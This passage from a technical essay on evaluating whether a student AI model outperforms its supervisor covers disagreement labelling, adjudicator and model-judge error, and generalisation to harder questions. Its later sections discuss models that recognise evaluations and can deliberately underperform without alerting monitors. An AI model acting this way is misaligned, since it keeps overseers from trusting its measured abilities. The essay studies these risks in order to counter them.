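Medical device makers have used this shortcut. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) describes an update to a neural network that screens alarms from implanted heart monitors. The old and new versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those. The researchers knew from an earlier study that the old version rejected 72.7% of false alarms, and from this they estimated that the new one rejected 87.5%. On a separate set of 1,372 recordings, all labelled, the new version rejected 88.9%.

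The agreement between those two figures offers limited reassurance, because the update's gain differed between the two analyses. On the second set, the old version rejected 81.4% of false alarms, compared with the 72.7% assumed in the first analysis, so the update gained 7.5 points rather than 14.8. The two sets came from different patients, and both gains may be right for their own set. Musgrove and colleagues list drift in the data as a limitation, because it can make the old version's measured performance out of date. In the terms used here, labelled disagreements give *s* − *a*, so a developer who adds an outdated value of *a* will also get an outdated value of *s*.

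The same labels also yield the limit on new errors, ε. Suppose 37 of 92 labelled disagreements turn out to be new errors. The 95% interval for the share of disagreements that are new errors is then about 0.30 to 0.50. In Case A, where *d* = 0.10, this corresponds to about 3% to 5% of all questions. The student is certain to be more accurate than the supervisor if new errors are below 5%. On two-answer questions, showing that ε is below *d*/2 is equivalent to showing that *w* is above one half.

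A single new error refutes error containment, but finding none in a labeled sample, however many labels it has, cannot confirm it for a large pool. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* reports a McNemar comparison between a specialized tool and a language model working alone. In the test on delays in care, the tool was right and the language model wrong in 34 cases, and the reverse never happened. The tool is almost certainly better on such cases, but at 95% confidence, the language model could still be right and the tool wrong in up to about 8% of disagreements.

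### When the adjudicator makes mistakes

Whoever supplies the true labels, the adjudicator, will get some of them wrong. Suppose an adjudicator on two-answer questions picks the wrong side in a share *e* of disagreements, regardless of who is right. The observed win share is then

*w*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *w*)*e*

which is closer to one half than *w* is, by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. A true win share of 0.60 looks like 0.58 if the adjudicator errs 10% of the time and like 0.56 if it errs 20% of the time. The student still appears to be ahead, but the number of labels needed to show it rises from 92 to about 146 or 263.

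An adjudicator that shares the supervisor's misconceptions does more damage. Suppose the student in Case A makes 60 corrections and 40 new errors, and this adjudicator rejects 18 of the corrections but accepts only 2 of the new errors. The student then appears to win 44 disagreements and to be 1.2 points behind the supervisor, when it is 2 points ahead. More labels from this adjudicator would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

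This bias works against the student, so if a developer has reason to think that the adjudicator favours the supervisor, a student that still wins more than half the disagreements has passed a harder test than necessary. An adjudicator that makes the same mistakes as the student, as another model trained on similar data might, is more dangerous because it will accept the student's new errors as corrections.

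The questions on which the student and supervisor disagree also tend to be hard, so an adjudicator is probably less accurate on them than it is overall. But an expert labeling 100 questions can spend more time on each than an expert labeling 1,000.

Errors in published answer keys can also make strong models look less accurate than they are, as in the physics benchmarks described earlier. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a test of recognizing difficult images. For each of the five most accurate models, 31% to 37% of errors were on images that the study's judges called mislabelled. Correcting for this raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%. The corrected figure may still be too low, because the judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

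### How far a model judge can replace true labels

Expert labels are expensive, so developers often use another model to judge the answers and a few true labels to correct for its bias. One common correction, prediction-powered inference, averages the judge's scores over a large set of answers, then adds the average of the true score minus the judge's score on a small labelled set. If the judge passes 78% of 10,000 answers, and passes 79 of 100 labelled answers when 82 are right, the corrected estimate is 0.78 + 0.03 = 0.81.

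The correction is unbiased, but its precision depends mostly on the small set of answers with true labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) splits the variance into two terms, one that shrinks as the judge scores more answers and one that shrinks only with more true labels.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) bounds how much a judge can reduce the number of true labels needed. The bound applies to any unbiased method that combines randomly sampled true labels with the judge's yes-or-no scores. If ρ is now the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, the judge can reduce the number of true labels by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). The paper also proves that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's scores are right at least half the time but no more often than the model under evaluation. Such a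 judge can therefore at best halve the number of true labels needed, however many answers it scores.

A developer whose student may have become more accurate than every available judge faces this limit on how far a judge can reduce the number of labels needed. Better judges can reduce it further, and one that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could cut it to a quarter. The limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

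In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and MT-Bench, the savings stayed below the factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU they were often much smaller. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of yes-or-no scores helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two for models at or above the judge's level.

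The same formula applies to the disagreements alone. Suppose the true win share is 0.6, the judge can score unlimited disagreements, and it errs equally often whichever side is right:

| Judge's accuracy on disagreements | True labels needed instead of 92 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 89 |
| 0.70 | 78 |
| 0.80 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 34 |

A judge must be right on well over 80% of these contested questions to save more than half of the labels. Using the supervisor as the judge saves none, because it always picks its own answer.

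Dorner and colleagues prove that if several students on two-answer questions all satisfy error containment, scoring them against the supervisor's answers without any adjustment ranks them in reverse order of accuracy. Each student's accuracy is *a* + *d* and its score is 1 − *d*, so each supervisor error that a student corrects raises its accuracy and lowers its score.

More recent work still needs outside information. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) considers judges that compare pairs of answers and may prefer longer ones. In the standard statistical model, the comparisons alone can't show how much of an answer's success comes from quality and how much from the judge's bias, so separating the two requires either outside labels or an assumption. Among 15 real judges, the cheap ones strongly preferred longer answers and the most capable ones did not. *Robust LLM Evaluation with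 Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of passing right and wrong answers into the estimate, and can let them vary between groups of questions. Fiedler found that those rates can also differ between the two models in a comparison.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A developer can now measure the win share on questions with known answers, but the questions of interest may have none. Does the win share carry over? It can move in either direction. Here are four sets of two-answer questions on which the errors of student and supervisor are unrelated:

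| Questions | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Disagreement rate | Win share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Harder, student still ahead | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Harder, student level | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Harder, student behind | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The disagreement rate rises sharply on all three harder sets, so the developer should recognize that the known-answer questions are a poor guide. But the developer can't tell from the rate which of the three has happened without also knowing that the errors are unrelated.

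No study discussed here directly measures how the win share changes with difficulty. The closest evidence concerns whether training on easy questions improves performance on hard ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap between the training and test levels grew. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest questions did well on nearby levels but much worse from about the middle level upwards. When the gap was wide enough, training sometimes made a model less accurate.

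In contrast, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that nearly every training method improved performance on hard problems after training only on easier ones, though accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex. The exception was plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Kordi and colleagues used only this method, so the two results may not conflict. A student trained by reinforcement learning may carry more of its advantage over to hard questions than Kordi's results suggest.

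One way to check the trend is to measure the win share on easy, medium and hard questions with known answers and extend the line. If the questions are ranked by how hard people find them, however, the trend may not reflect difficulty for the student. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or expert ratings, had little or no correlation with how hard the questions were for models.

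A weaker assumption limits how far the win share might shift between known-answer questions and the others. If it is 0.6 on known-answer questions and may differ by up to 0.1 on the others, the student's lead is between 0 and 4 points in Case A and between 0 and 10 points in Case B. If it may differ by up to 0.2, the student could be 2 points behind in Case A and 5 points behind in Case B. With a measured win share of 0.9, the shift could be much larger before the student fell behind.

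Some questions can't be checked now but can be later, such as forecasting questions and questions that an experiment will settle. A developer can store both models' answers to these and calculate the win share when the results arrive. This tests the student on questions that nobody could answer at the time. However, the questions that get settled are still a selected subset, and they are probably easier than those that stay open.

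### Students that err selectively

Besides changing with the questions, the win share could change because the student behaves differently when it expects someone to check its answers. A student that can recognize tests could do its best on them and err on other questions. The developer then couldn't infer the student's win share elsewhere from its win share on known-answer questions, no matter how many labels the developer collected or how well the two sets of questions matched in difficulty. The student might not need to recognize tests if it can tell which questions have answers that people already know.

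Current models often recognize evaluations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41% of samples in its own tests, and in 51% when the model reasoned longest. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI suggests that developers can treat evaluations in which a model reasons about its grading much like evaluations it saw during training.

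The system card also reports that Astra seems able to underperform on evaluations when prompted to, without alerting monitors built to catch this. That shows the model can err selectively on request, but not that it does so unprompted.

A model can recognize a test without changing its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were separate abilities. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding statements of awareness to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removing them, had at most small effects on the models' answers.

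A developer could therefore drop the questions on which the student mentions being tested and recalculate the win share. OpenAI did something similar with its simulated coding tasks. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned being evaluated. But this check detects only awareness that the model writes down. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore also measures whether models can tell evaluations from real use when asked, though a model could hide this ability by deliberately answering wrongly.

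If an expert can answer the questions of interest given enough time and money, the developer can avoid the problem by choosing at random which ones to check, after the student has answered them all. The student can't know which answers will be checked, and the labelled disagreements are a random sample of all the disagreements. This is impossible for questions that no one can answer.

The assumption-free interval holds even for a student that errs on purpose, because its derivation allows every way of filling the cells. Suppose the student in Case A is right in 60% of its disagreements with the supervisor on tests, but deliberately wrong in all of them elsewhere. If the disagreement rate on those other questions is still 10% and the supervisor is still 80% accurate, the student's accuracy there is 0.70, the lower end of the interval. To do worse, the student would have to disagree more often,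 and the developer would see that.

Supervisor accuracy and the disagreement rate *d* both have to hold on the questions of interest, though. The developer should measure *d* on those questions rather than on the test, since a student that behaves differently on tests may also disagree at a different rate. Supervisor accuracy is harder to establish. It doesn't depend on the student if the supervisor answers alone, but a persuasive student could lead the supervisor into errors if the supervisor sees its answer or reasoning first. If the supervisor is itself a model that can recognize tests, it may also be less accurate outside them.
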